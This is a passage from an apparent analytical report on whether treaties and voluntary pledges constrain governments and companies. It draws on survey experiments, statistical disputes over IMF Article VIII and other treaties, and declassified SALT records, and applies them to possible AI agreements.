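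A government that joins an agreement to win approval has reason to comply only if its audience would object to a breach. Political scientists test whether audiences would object with survey experiments, giving randomly chosen respondents different versions of a story about a leader and comparing their reactions. Michael Tomz pioneered the approach in 2007, and later work has applied it to climate pledges, which, like many AI pledges, carry no formal penalties.

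*Do Pledges Bind?* (Casler, Clark and Zucker, 2024) reports three such experiments in the United States. In the first, respondents chose between invented candidates whose age, policies and other traits varied at random. A candidate's position on the American climate commitment was among the strongest predictors of the choice, in both general elections and Democratic primaries. In the second, respondents disapproved when a president's policies missed the climate target, particularly if other countries were meeting theirs. Some Republicans disapproved too, but this did not affect their choice of candidate once they had other policies to consider.

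The third experiment was designed to separate the effect of a broken promise from that of a weak policy. Every respondent read that the president's policies were generally good for the climate, and some also read that the policies would probably help to meet the country's goals. Those who read the extra sentence approved more. Casler and colleagues conclude that meeting a commitment matters to voters in itself. But the extra sentence may have made the policies sound stronger, so this result is weaker evidence than the random switching in Jena.

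Foreign criticism can further reduce a government's approval at home, but only in some cases. Tingley and Tomz, in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, asked Americans to imagine that their country had promised to cut carbon emissions by 25 percent. Criticism from other countries had little effect when the government kept the promise in full or made no attempt to. It reduced approval when the government had made some progress but fallen short, presumably because respondents were unsure how to judge partial compliance. An apology softened the effect considerably, while defiance did little to soften it. A reputation-seeker that falls slightly short may thus lose less approval by admitting it than by arguing.

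The public can reward a government for making a pledge as well as for keeping it. Tingley (2019), in *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion*, found that Americans supported emissions controls much more in scenarios where the government had joined the Paris Agreement, although the agreement's targets are voluntary. In experiments across ten major emitting countries, *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* found that a government's pledge increased foreign publics' support for ambitious policy only if the pledge was unconditional. An adjustment clause may therefore reassure a party that fears falling behind its rivals, but earn it less goodwill than a firm promise would.

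Avoiding regulation is another reason for companies to seek approval. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, described voluntary environmental programmes to voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less likely to seek strict regulation, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined. A company with this motive would want its competitors to sign too, even if it had no wish to slow them down. An observer could easily mistake this for a desire to constrain rivals.

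### What the public wants from AI rules

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people punish a government or company for breaking an AI pledge. The closest evidence is about which AI rules people prefer. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States for *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Respondents chose one proposal from each of several invented pairs. Each proposal put safety or innovation first, relied on governments or companies, and operated nationally or internationally.

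People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The average preferences for government over company control and for international over national rules were each about a quarter as large. Results in the two leading AI powers differed from the overall pattern. Chinese respondents preferred national rules and showed no statistically significant preference for safety, while Americans strongly preferred safety but had no preference between national and international rules.

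An American government might therefore lose more approval by weakening safety rules at home than by leaving an international agreement. Two American polls are consistent with this. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter regulation even if the country might lose its lead. Fathom's *AI Governance* found that support for international coordination on artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) fell sharply when the question mentioned giving up American control.

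The public may also discount accusations from a rival government. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li 2026) found in parallel surveys that Americans and Chinese each trusted their own government most and the other country's least. On climate, however, Tingley and Tomz found that criticism from allies was not significantly more effective than criticism from other countries, so distrust of the accuser may matter less than expected.

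### From students to governments and companies

The experiments are better evidence about the direction of an effect than about its size. Four euros is a small temptation, and people might abandon a promise or a rule they voted for if the gain were large enough. The short duration of the experiments could bias the results the other way. The Brown sessions lasted little more than half an hour, so the students had no long-term relationships to protect, while governments and companies may deal with one another for decades.

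Organisations also differ from individuals. The people who negotiated an agreement may feel strong ownership of it, but the engineers who have to follow it may never have been consulted. Dal Bó and colleagues doubt whether their result extends from small groups to states. However, unlike the students in Jena, an organisation can turn a promise into procedures that outlast the people who made it.

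Survey experiments have a different weakness. The experimenter tells respondents about the breach, so detection is almost certain, whereas real voters may never hear of a secret training run. Punishment by voters also deters leaders only if they expect it, and Trachtenberg's historical cases cast doubt on whether they do. Climate negotiators seem to take public criticism more seriously. According to UC San Diego's *Naming and Shaming Can Be Effective to Get Countries to Act*, 77 percent of more than 800 diplomats and experts approved of using such criticism to enforce the Paris Agreement.

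None of these experiments gave participants a rival they wanted to hold back, so they show much more about reputation than about constraining rivals. They also can't show which motive a particular company has. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) found that companies that signed early tended to score higher. But nobody randomly imposed the same commitments on the others, so the scores can't show whether early signers were already more likely to comply or whether choosing to sign made them more likely to do so.

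Researchers could get closer to the Brown design by studying a law that binds every AI developer. They would record which companies supported the law during public consultation, then compare how well supporters and opponents complied. The main difficulty is that companies may not reveal their real views in submissions written for regulators, whereas the students voted anonymously.

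## Treaty statistics: do agreements change members or only sort them?

Nobody can assign governments to treaties at random, as the computer at Brown assigned a fine to groups of students, so political scientists have spent more than twenty years looking for other ways to separate the effects of membership from selection effects. In most of their work, they suspect that a government's motive for joining affects both whether it joins and whether it complies. They can't observe that motive, so they try to remove its influence from their estimates.

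### The dispute over Article VIII

The most instructive argument about selection concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) founding treaty. A country that accepts it promises not to restrict payments on its current account. For example, the government must let an importer obtain foreign currency to pay a foreign bill. IMF members can put off accepting the rule for as long as they like, but they can't withdraw once they have accepted it. The IMF offers no direct reward for accepting and seldom punishes a breach.

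Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, studied which governments accepted the rule and which kept it between 1967 and 1997. Governments that had accepted it restricted payments in 26 percent of the years in her data, compared with 76 percent for the others. Part of that gap arises because the two groups had different economies. After adjusting for conditions such as growth and currency reserves, she estimated that accepting the rule made a government up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions.

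In Simmons's explanation, the motive is reputation. A government accepts the rule to convince traders and investors that it will stay open to business, and then complies because it would lose their trust by breaking it. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of a region's countries that had accepted the rule went with a 31 percent increase in the rate at which the others accepted it. Governments were also more likely to break the rule when their neighbours restricted payments, presumably because investors blame a government less for doing what everyone nearby is doing. This fits her explanation, but she inferred the motive partly from compliance, so using it to predict compliance would be circular.

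Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, re-analysed the same data and argued that most of the effect was selection. The IMF usually pressed a country to lift its restrictions before encouraging it to accept the rule. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent over roughly the four years before signing. In those years they behaved much like countries that had already signed. Even decades earlier, they had been less likely to impose restrictions than countries that never signed.

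Adjusting for economic conditions doesn't solve this problem if something unmeasured, such as political will, leads a government both to sign and to keep payments open. Von Stein therefore built a statistical model with a separate term for unmeasured causes in each decision:

tendency to sign = measured conditions + μ

tendency to restrict = measured conditions + ε

She estimated the second equation separately for signatories and non-signatories, for three equations in all. If μ and ε are unrelated, an ordinary comparison measures the treaty's effect correctly. If they are negatively correlated, the hidden causes that make a government sign also make it restrict less, and an ordinary comparison counts their effect as part of the treaty's.

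The model is used to find hidden causes by looking at decisions that a country's economy doesn't predict. A country that signs although its economy made that unlikely probably has a high μ. If such countries also restrict payments less often than their economies would suggest, the same hidden cause is probably behind both decisions. Von Stein estimated a correlation of −0.53 among signatories, which was highly statistically significant, and −0.34 among non-signatories, which was not significant.

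She then calculated how likely an average non-signatory would have been to impose restrictions if it had signed, with its hidden causes unchanged. Signing reduced the probability by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country had lifted its restrictions, and by almost nothing after that. She estimated that selection accounted for 31 to 95 percent of the effect that the ordinary method had found, depending on the year. She concluded that Article VIII works mainly as a screening device. Becoming a signatory takes enough political effort to deter governments that don't mean to comply, much as the entry burden deters strategic parties in theory.

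### Screening and constraining at once

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both sort its members and change their behavior. They expect sorting because nobody would believe a promise that governments made frivolously. But a government that signed in good faith may later face a crisis it did not foresee. It should then try harder to avoid imposing restrictions than a government that made no promise, because it has staked its reputation on the rule.

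They also dispute what the years before signing show. A government that plans to sign might lift its restrictions early to make sure it can cope without them, in which case the treaty has changed its behaviour before it signs. Von Stein had considered this and thought it unlikely, because countries were less likely to impose restrictions in the year they signed than in later years, which would be odd if they were trying to build a reputation.

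Their statistical objections are more damaging. Von Stein's model assumes that the hidden causes follow a particular bell-shaped distribution, which nobody can check. It also assumes that some variables affect whether a country signs but don't directly affect whether it restricts payments, and she gave no theoretical reason to believe that. She also included a variable marking the years after a country had signed. Only signatories can have such years, so the variable predicts membership perfectly, which leaves the standard method with no valid solution. The model gave 1,232 observations a probability of signing above 0.999999.

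Simmons and Hopkins also found that von Stein had changed several things at once, including how the analysis handled the time since a country's last restriction. To isolate selection on hidden causes, they ran her model twice, changing only whether the hidden correlations were fixed at zero or free to vary.

| Analysis | Estimated reduction in the chance of restrictions, in percentage points |
|---|---|
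| Raw difference between signatories and others | 50 |
| Simmons, adjusting for measured conditions | Up to 27 |
| Von Stein, also adjusting for hidden causes | 13 in the first year after lifting restrictions, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins, von Stein's model with hidden causes ignored | 14 in the first year, 16 in the second |
| Simmons and Hopkins, von Stein's model with hidden causes included | 10 in the first year, 13 in the second |
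| Simmons and Hopkins, matched countries | 18 in the year of signing, 24 in the year after |

For the last row, Simmons and Hopkins used a different method. They paired signatories with non-signatories that had imposed restrictions equally often in the previous four years and were similar in other ways. They also tried to measure political will, reasoning that a government that really wanted an open economy would probably have freed capital flows and joined the world trade system too. They found good matches for 42 to 47 of the 66 signatories they could study.

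This is a sensible way to measure motive without circularity, because it relies on what a government did in other areas before it signed. But matching can only adjust for measured differences. The estimate for the year after signing is also imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4 to 43 points.

### How much the hidden causes could explain

The dispute puts rough limits on how much unmeasured motives could matter for Article VIII. In the like-for-like comparison, which changes one assumption at a time, allowing for hidden causes reduced the estimated effect of signing by 20 to 30 percent. In von Stein's own figures, the reduction is as high as 95 percent. The lower range is a more credible measure of what her model attributes to selection, but it still depends on a model that Simmons and Hopkins consider unsound. On either estimate, a forecaster who knew only a country's economic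 conditions would have missed something that affected both signing and compliance.

Neither analysis identifies this hidden cause. Von Stein suggests it could be a government's commitment to liberal economic policies or its desire to be in good standing with the IMF. A government committed to liberal policies would probably keep payments open even if nobody was watching, but one motivated by its reputation might impose restrictions again once the IMF's opinion mattered less to it. Either motive would produce the same negative correlation, so a negotiator who knew that hidden causes were important still wouldn't know which signatories to watch.

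The hidden cause may be something other than a motive, such as a competent finance ministry, which could make it easier both to accept the rule and to manage without restrictions. Research on industry pledges has the same difficulty, even when it follows individual plants, because a well-run company may be more likely both to sign and to perform well.

### Estimating preferences from other treaties

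In *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment* (2013), the political scientist Yonatan Lupu found a way to measure part of what von Stein had treated as hidden. He estimated each state's preferences from the other treaties it had and had not joined, much as researchers use legislators' votes to place them on a political scale. If two states have similar governments and economies but one has joined far more treaties, they probably differ in how they regard treaty commitments.

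Lupu then compared members of three human rights treaties with non-members that had similar estimated preferences. States that ratified the convention on discrimination against women still had better records on women's rights. He found no significant improvement from the Convention Against Torture or the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. So selection doesn't explain every treaty effect.

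Unlike von Stein's, his method gives a forecaster something to measure before a state joins. An analyst could try it on AI developers by looking at which earlier pledges each had signed, although there are far fewer companies and pledges than states and treaties. But the score measures willingness to join, and an analyst could infer little from it about the reasons. A government that joins treaties because it believes in them could have the same score as one that joins them for praise.

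*Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (Fuhrmann and Lupu, 2016) applies the approach to the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT). States that had ratified the NPT were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after the analysis accounted for their preferences about treaties. This is the most relevant of the statistical results for an AI agreement between rival powers, because the NPT deals with a dangerous technology and includes inspections.

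*Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, summarises two explanations for the treaty's effect. One is that the treaty spreads information about what other states are doing, which makes cheating riskier. The other is that it works through domestic politics. Some of the information comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency, because members must admit its inspectors. According to CSIS, no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. North Korea, the only state to have withdrawn, tested its first weapon after leaving.

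It is hard to know how much of this record is due to the treaty. A companion article, CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, notes that thirteen quantitative studies reached mixed results and asks whether statistics can settle the question. Nearly every state has joined, and very few have ever tried to build nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and all three built them, but they may have stayed out to keep that option. A convincing comparison would need states that wanted the bomb just as much but joined anyway, and there are few of those.

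A state's general preference for treaties is also a poor proxy for whether it wants nuclear weapons. A state might readily join treaties on trade, shipping and human rights and still want nuclear weapons because of one hostile neighbour. Fuhrmann and Lupu's adjustment would then treat that state like a peaceful one with a similar treaty record.

### Joining a treaty in order to break it

Among dictatorships, the Convention Against Torture seems to have attracted those that tortured more, unlike the earlier cases, in which better-behaved states joined. Hollyer and Rosendorff (2011), in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?*, examined 129 authoritarian regimes between 1985 and 1996, 74 of which never signed. Before signing, the regimes that eventually signed were about 15 percentage points more likely to be in the worst of three categories for torture, a difference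 on the edge of statistical significance.

Hollyer and Rosendorff argue that these rulers signed because they intended to break the treaty and wanted their opponents to know it. The convention has little effect on a dictator in office. But if he falls from power, he may face prosecution or extradition in any member state he flees to, and this risk is greater if his own country has signed. Signing is therefore least risky for a ruler who is confident that he can stay in power, including by using torture.

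Suppose, using invented numbers, that signing exposes a deposed ruler to a penalty of 10. A ruler with a 10 percent chance of losing power faces an expected penalty of 1, while one with a 50 percent chance faces an expected penalty of 5. If frightening the opposition is worth 3 to each of them, only the more secure ruler signs. The opposition can then tell which kind of ruler it faces and may decide that resistance is not worth the risk. If the penalty were only 2, both rulers would sign, and if it were 40, neither would. In this example, signing distinguishes the two rulers only when the penalty is between 6 and 30.

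In Hollyer and Rosendorff's full model, a ruler's security depends on how hard he and his opponents fight. Rulers who value office most use more repression, so they are more likely to stay in power and more willing to sign. Hollyer and Rosendorff cite Chad, which signed in 1995 while Idriss Déby's government was torturing its opponents and fighting several armed groups. Déby won an election the next year, amid reports of extensive irregularities, and some of the groups made peace the year after that. Hollyer and Rosendorff accept that a single case is only suggestive.

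Their main test is whether signatories stayed in power longer. At any given time, a regime that had signed was about half as likely to fall as a similar one that had not. That fits the theory, but the test can't distinguish between three possible explanations: determined rulers may be more likely to sign, the signature may discourage the opposition, or the threat of prosecution may make rulers cling to power. Rulers who signed for some other reason could also have been more secure to begin with.

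James Vreeland, another political scientist, explains the link between torture and signing differently. In his account, dictatorships that allow several political parties torture more people because they have more open dissent, but those parties can also press for concessions, and signing the convention is a minor one. The ruler therefore signs to placate the opposition, not to intimidate it as Hollyer and Rosendorff argue. Intimidation doesn't fit any of the usual three motives. It resembles the reputation motive, but the ruler wants his audience to fear him, whereas Simmons's strategic ratifiers want praise.

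When Vreeland controlled for opposition parties and many other factors, the link between torture and signing was no longer statistically significant. Hollyer and Rosendorff reply that the link's estimated size had barely changed, and that torture and opposition parties occur together too often for the data to separate their effects easily. Much the same results therefore fit two opposite motives for signing.

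These cases also reverse the usual bias, because if the worst offenders are the most likely to join, a simple comparison of members with non-members will make a treaty look less effective than it is. Hollyer and Rosendorff found some evidence that torture declined after regimes signed, perhaps because a frightened opposition gave them less reason to use it. A government could therefore join without intending to comply and still come closer to compliance afterwards.

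### Asking governments why they joined

Kreps and Arend (2006), in *Why States Follow the Rules*, studied motives directly instead of trying to remove their effect. They chose nineteen global and regional powers and four treaties from the 1990s: the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, the treaty banning anti-personnel land mines, the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, and the agreement that set up the World Trade Organization. They read official documents, speeches and statements to find the reasons each government gave.

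Established theories of international relations make different predictions about these treaties, and each theory roughly matches a different motive for joining. Structural realists think states worry about their position relative to rivals, so they expect little support for any treaty that limits a state's weapons. Neoliberal institutionalists expect states to join when everyone gains from cooperating. Constructivists add that a state may come to see a treaty as part of its identity. Kreps and Arend concluded that none of these theories alone could predict which states would support which treaties.

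Their alternative, the positional theory, starts from a state's relations with other powers. The state may be a hegemon that can largely set the rules, a partner with mostly cooperative relations, a competitor that cooperates on some matters, or an adversary with hostile relations. The theory also includes how far a treaty intrudes on sovereignty, how well others can verify and enforce it, and how widely governments agree on its value.

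Their ratings for the test ban fit this fairly well.

| Position | High support | Medium support | Low support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Ukraine, United Kingdom | Nigeria, South Africa | None |
| Competitor | Argentina, Brazil | Russia | China |
| Adversary | None | None | Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, Pakistan |
| Hegemon | None | None | United States |

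The fit is less impressive than it looks, because Kreps and Arend developed the theory from these same states and treaties. A proper test would use the theory to predict how states respond to a treaty that wasn't used to develop it. The theory could at least make such predictions, because a state's position is usually visible before it decides whether to join.

The competitors are the most informative group. If position were all that mattered, Argentina, Brazil, Russia and China should have behaved alike. Kreps and Arend suggest that past nuclear ambitions explain some of the differences. Argentina and Brazil had once considered nuclear programmes but had already given them up under the NPT, so the test ban required little more of them. That suggests a state's aims matter as well as its position, but the differences could equally reflect depth, meaning how much the treaty required each state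 to change. China had weapons to maintain and would have given up more by renouncing tests permanently.

The ratings also measure more than compliance. Kreps and Arend use "adherence" to mean a state's whole involvement in a treaty, including whether it ratifies, passes the necessary laws, spends money and takes part in meetings. By their account, every state in the group except India and Pakistan had in practice fulfilled the test ban's terms. The United States and China had stopped testing but not ratified, and both received a low rating. The positional theory may therefore explain how strongly a government supports a treaty without explaining whether it complies.

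Kreps and Arend acknowledge that public statements give only a limited view of what decision-makers were thinking. A reason a government gave only after deciding whether to join can't count as a prediction of that decision.

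## The SALT archives: private motives and later conduct

Kreps and Arend had to rely on what governments told the public. For the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union, we can also read what American officials told one another. The US government has declassified many memoranda, minutes and cables from 1969 to 1972. These records predate the conduct we want to predict, so they meet the first condition for a fair test.

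### What the agreements limited

The talks produced two agreements in May 1972, known together as SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited systems for shooting down incoming missiles. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001), a collection of declassified documents, explains why governments saw such defences as dangerous. If both countries defended their whole territory, each would want more missiles to get through the other's defences, and then more defences against the other's new missiles.

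The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (text from the Federation of American Scientists) allowed each country two ABM sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site each. The treaty had no end date and also banned nationwide defences and any ABM system based at sea, in the air or in space.

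The other agreement, the Interim Agreement, froze the number of offensive missile launchers for five years. According to *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), which the staff of Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, prepared for the Moscow summit, the Soviet Union could have up to 62 modern submarines with 950 missiles, while the United States kept 41 with 656. The agreement did not cover bombers or the number of warheads on each missile, and the United States led in both. SALT II, signed in 1979, limited each country to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers combined, due to fall to 2,250, and set lower limits on those carrying several warheads.

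None of these agreements provided for inspectors in the other country. Under Article XII of the ABM Treaty, each side relied on its own "national technical means", chiefly satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other side's means or deliberately hide things from them. This kind of monitoring suited limits on large objects such as silos, submarines and radars. In June 1969, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*, the intelligence chief Richard Helms warned that clouds continuously covered more than half of the areas his agency needed to search. He still thought the agency could probably give timely warning of any cheating large enough to alter the strategic balance.

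President Nixon told the same meeting, "You must assume they will cheat." He also wanted his negotiators to ask for on-site inspection so that they could drop the demand in exchange for something else. A demand for inspection is therefore not always evidence that a government wants it.

### The split in Washington

The American officials who negotiated SALT disagreed about what it was for. Gerard Smith, the chief negotiator and head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and William Rogers, the secretary of state, thought any ABM deployment would upset the nuclear balance. Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, and his deputy David Packard saw missile defense as an area where the United States could win. *The Purposes of Arms Control* traces their confidence to American leads in precision manufacturing, electronics and computing.

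In August 1971, officials were debating whether the treaty should cover future technologies such as lasers. Smith (1971), in *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Delegation*, asked Nixon whether the United States wanted lasting stability or "just a temporary truce in ABMs" until better systems were ready. He warned that a truce could lead to a race for those systems.

In a May 1969 memorandum to Nixon, Kissinger wrote that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". He thought a complete ban on ABMs was probably not in the American interest, because it would help the Soviet Union retaliate after an American first strike. In Burr's account, Kissinger worried that a president facing a stronger Soviet retaliatory force might show less resolve in a crisis.

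The labels fit some of these officials less well than Maurer's account suggests. In *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Laird to President Nixon*, from January 1971, Laird appealed to stability, arguing that the United States had to protect its Minuteman missiles so that the Soviet Union would have no incentive to strike first. He also accepted that giving up the defence of cities might be a fair exchange for a good agreement. Later that year, Packard supported limits on future ABM systems while the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed them. The other side of the debate in Washington was also divided, since a January 1970 State Department paper favoured a wide-area ABM defence for diplomatic reasons.

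It is also unclear whose motive should count as the American one. Nixon made the final decision and, according to a book from Cornell University Press, purportedly said he had no confidence in Rogers and less than complete confidence in Smith. An analyst who read only the State Department's papers would have overestimated how much the government wanted stability.

### From twelve sites to two

In March 1969 Laird proposed Safeguard, a system of about a dozen ABM sites across the United States. The Senate approved money for its first phase that August only because the vice president broke a 50–50 tie. The American position in the talks then changed several times.

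| Date | American proposal or agreed limit | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| April 1970 | Each side may defend only its capital | Congress had come close to refusing money for Safeguard |
| March 1971 | Four American sites and one Soviet site | Congress seemed more willing to pay for defending missile silos |
| Summer 1971 | Three to one, then two to one | The Soviet delegation had rejected four to one |
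| May 1972 | Two sites each | The negotiators had worked out a compromise |
| 1974 | One site each | Congress had refused to fund a site at Washington |

Laird's preferred limits changed with what he thought Congress would fund. When Congress seemed likely to allow only two sites, he and Packard favoured strict limits, which would hold the Soviet Union to the same level. Once four sites looked possible, they regretted the April 1970 proposal, which the Soviet Union had already accepted in principle. Late in 1971, they became interested in placing short-range interceptors beside every missile silo, and proposed a treaty that would allow thousands of these while confining Soviet defences to Moscow. Nixon rejected the idea. This is some of the best evidence in the archives of a rival-constraint motive, because the preferred limit kept changing while the aim of restricting the Soviet Union more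 than the United States stayed the same.

The four-to-one demand has another explanation, though. Burr includes a letter in which Nixon told Rogers that he wanted the negotiating position to match the administration's budget requests. He worried that senators who had supported Safeguard would turn against an agreement that abandoned it. In August 1971, Kissinger privately admitted that he had "no military rationale" for the missile-defence sites. He kept asking for them because the administration had already requested them from Congress, and because they put pressure on the Soviet Union.

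The equal limits came about partly by accident. In April 1972 Laird himself suggested that each side defend its capital and one missile field. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Kissinger advised Nixon to wait and wrote that "our primary purpose is to constrain the Soviet offensive forces". Days later, as the two delegations flew back from a ski trip in Lapland, the American negotiator Raymond Garthoff discussed a similar arrangement with two Soviet colleagues as his personal view. The Soviet government treated it as an official offer, and its leader, Leonid Brezhnev, read it out to Kissinger in Moscow. Kissinger had planned to reject equal limits, according to Burr, but he accepted them.

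### What the Pentagon kept

Maurer argues that equal numbers hid several concessions to the officials who wanted an advantage. The United States could operate an ABM site, test components at agreed ranges, and withdraw from the agreement. It could also continue research on new kinds of ABM, as long as it did not test the banned types.

Allowing ABM tests made the treaty harder to verify. Under a complete ban, any test would have been a violation, but under the actual treaty the negotiators had to define which radars and which missile tests counted. Smith's side preferred the ban partly because it was easier to check. Laird and Packard accepted a greater risk of undetected Soviet cheating to keep their own options open, although a party that wants to constrain its rival might be expected to insist on strict verification.

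The permission for research is weaker evidence of motive, because officials on both sides of the argument supported it. Ronald Spiers, who ran the State Department's political-military bureau, favoured a ban on developing space-based and mobile systems. But he advised against limiting research on fixed land-based ones, so that a technical surprise would not catch the United States unprepared.

Article XV, the withdrawal clause, allows a party to leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests", and the party must say what those events are. Maurer writes that officials in the Pentagon and on the National Security Council staff insisted on explicit withdrawal provisions, which Smith's side and the Soviet delegates thought unnecessary. But the two delegations had already included the general clause in a joint draft by September 1971, and the nuclear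 test ban treaty of 1963 has very similar wording. The clause is therefore weak evidence of who planned to leave.

The real dispute in the winter of 1971 was over a narrower right to withdraw if no acceptable treaty on offensive weapons followed within a set time, such as five years. Odeen and Sonnenfeldt, in *Memorandum From Philip Odeen and Helmut Sonnenfeldt*, told Kissinger that Laird wanted this right. The Soviet Union had objected to it. Moorer (1971), in *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff*, had gone further and asked for the ABM limits to lapse automatically after two years. Neither term is in the treaty. Instead, the American delegation formally warned on 9 May 1972 that American supreme interests could be in jeopardy if the two sides had not agreed on more complete limits on offensive weapons within five years (quoted in National Institute for Public Policy,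 2022).

The clearest plan to leave is in Kissinger's briefing notes. They describe the agreements as "stopping at least part of their programs while we continue our own programs". They add that if the Soviet offensive threat grew too large, the United States could break out of the ABM Treaty and "Nothing is lost", because it would have gained time to develop a better defence. The notes were written to answer critics who thought the agreements favoured Moscow, which was a reason to exaggerate the American advantage. But Nixon's private remarks were similar. The Office of the Historian's *Conversation Among President Nixon, the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* records him before the summit asking for reassurance that an agreement would not end the new submarine programme, and calling submarines "an area we've got to be ahead in".

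### The Soviet side

The evidence on Soviet motives is far thinner, and most of it comes from Americans. During the first round of talks, the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, worried that ABM systems were destabilising. In November 1971 the Soviet delegation proposed an explicit ban on defending national territory, which Smith took as evidence that the Soviet Union had accepted mutual deterrence. But a government that expected to lose a race in missile defence would have made the same proposal. By 1970 CIA analysts had also noticed that the Soviet Union was scaling back its defences around Moscow, probably because it realised that a determined attack could overwhelm them.

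Soviet negotiators were not speaking freely either, even in informal meetings that seemed private. Burr notes that two of them wore hidden recorders in these meetings with Americans to assure their own military that they had given away no secrets.

Later testimony is mixed. Maurer cites memoirs and interviews that give some reason to believe Soviet leaders still sought a margin of nuclear superiority. A paper in the U.S. Senate's *International Negotiation* argued at the time that Americans had wrongly assumed the Soviet Union shared their objectives. These sources justify some doubt about Soviet intentions, but they don't establish a motive that we could use to predict Soviet conduct.

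### Krasnoyarsk

The worst violation was the large early-warning radar near Krasnoyarsk, far inside Soviet territory. The treaty restricted such radars to the periphery so that they could not guide the defence of the interior. American satellites photographed the radar in 1983, while it was under construction. For years the Soviet government maintained that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed, although it let members of the US Congress visit the site in 1987. In October 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar violated the treaty, and the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle it.

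Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) observe in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* that the treaty's designers thought an illegal early-warning radar very unlikely because the other side would almost certainly see it. They conclude that Soviet leaders expected detection and assumed that the American response would be tolerable.

That conflicts with the simple theory of when parties should cheat, which predicts that when detection is nearly certain, a party that gains more from a breach than it loses will withdraw openly. But the theory assumed that a rival who discovered a violation would stop restraining itself. If the Soviet Union had withdrawn, the United States would have been free to build a nationwide defence, whereas one misplaced radar was unlikely to end the treaty. The United States remained a member and demanded the radar's removal for more than six years. A violation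 can therefore be attractive even under excellent surveillance if it is too small to make the other side leave.

The radar is also weak evidence that the Soviet Union wanted a military advantage. Former Soviet officials said that the permitted sites were much further north, where building on frozen ground would have cost more and taken longer. If they were right, the chosen site mainly saved money and time, which might have tempted a party with any motive for signing. However, the officials gave this explanation long after the event, and it made the decision look less threatening.

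### Disputes and the treaty that nobody ratified

Most complaints concerned less obvious breaches. Article XIII created a Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments could question each other's conduct in private. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) notes that the commission could not impose sanctions but kept the two sides talking when other diplomacy broke down. In 1975, the United States complained that the Soviet Union had used an anti-aircraft radar during missile tests in a way that might give it an ABM role, and the activity stopped. According to the Federation of American Scientists, every Soviet activity that the United States questioned there either stopped or had a satisfactory explanation, though its summary doesn't mention Krasnoyarsk.

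SALT II had even less legal force. President Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the treaty never took effect. Both countries still kept to its main numerical limits for years. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against the treaty, but as president he promised not to undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed the same restraint. In 1985 he decided to dismantle a missile submarine to stay within one of its limits.

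Reagan announced in May 1986 that the United States would no longer follow SALT II, and that November the country exceeded one of the treaty's limits by equipping another bomber with cruise missiles. He cited Soviet violations, including a second new type of land-based missile when the treaty allowed only one. Moscow claimed the missile was a modernised version of an old one.

Carter's reasons for signing cannot explain why Reagan complied. One plausible explanation is that the Soviet Union could have added missiles faster than the United States, so even a president who disliked the treaty had a reason to keep its limits. Reagan's promise resembles an adjustment clause, because it made American restraint explicitly depend on Soviet restraint.

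### Was Soviet cheating a pattern?

Sceptics regard Krasnoyarsk as typical. Before SALT II was complete, the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* cited allegations that the Soviet Union had stretched SALT I to its legal limits or broken it, and was developing ways to obstruct American monitoring. Koch and colleagues compare Krasnoyarsk with violations by interwar Germany, Iraq and North Korea, and conclude that authoritarian governments are less likely than democracies to comply. On this view, analysts should pay more attention to the type of government than to its reasons for signing.

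Their comparison can't show how often authoritarian states cheat, because they chose four cases in which someone had cheated. They acknowledge that critics might call the sample skewed, but reply that very few arms control agreements have never been violated. And one of the violators, the Weimar Republic, was a democracy. They explain its conduct by the fact that the victors of the First World War had forced the Treaty of Versailles on it, so the circumstances of joining matter after all.

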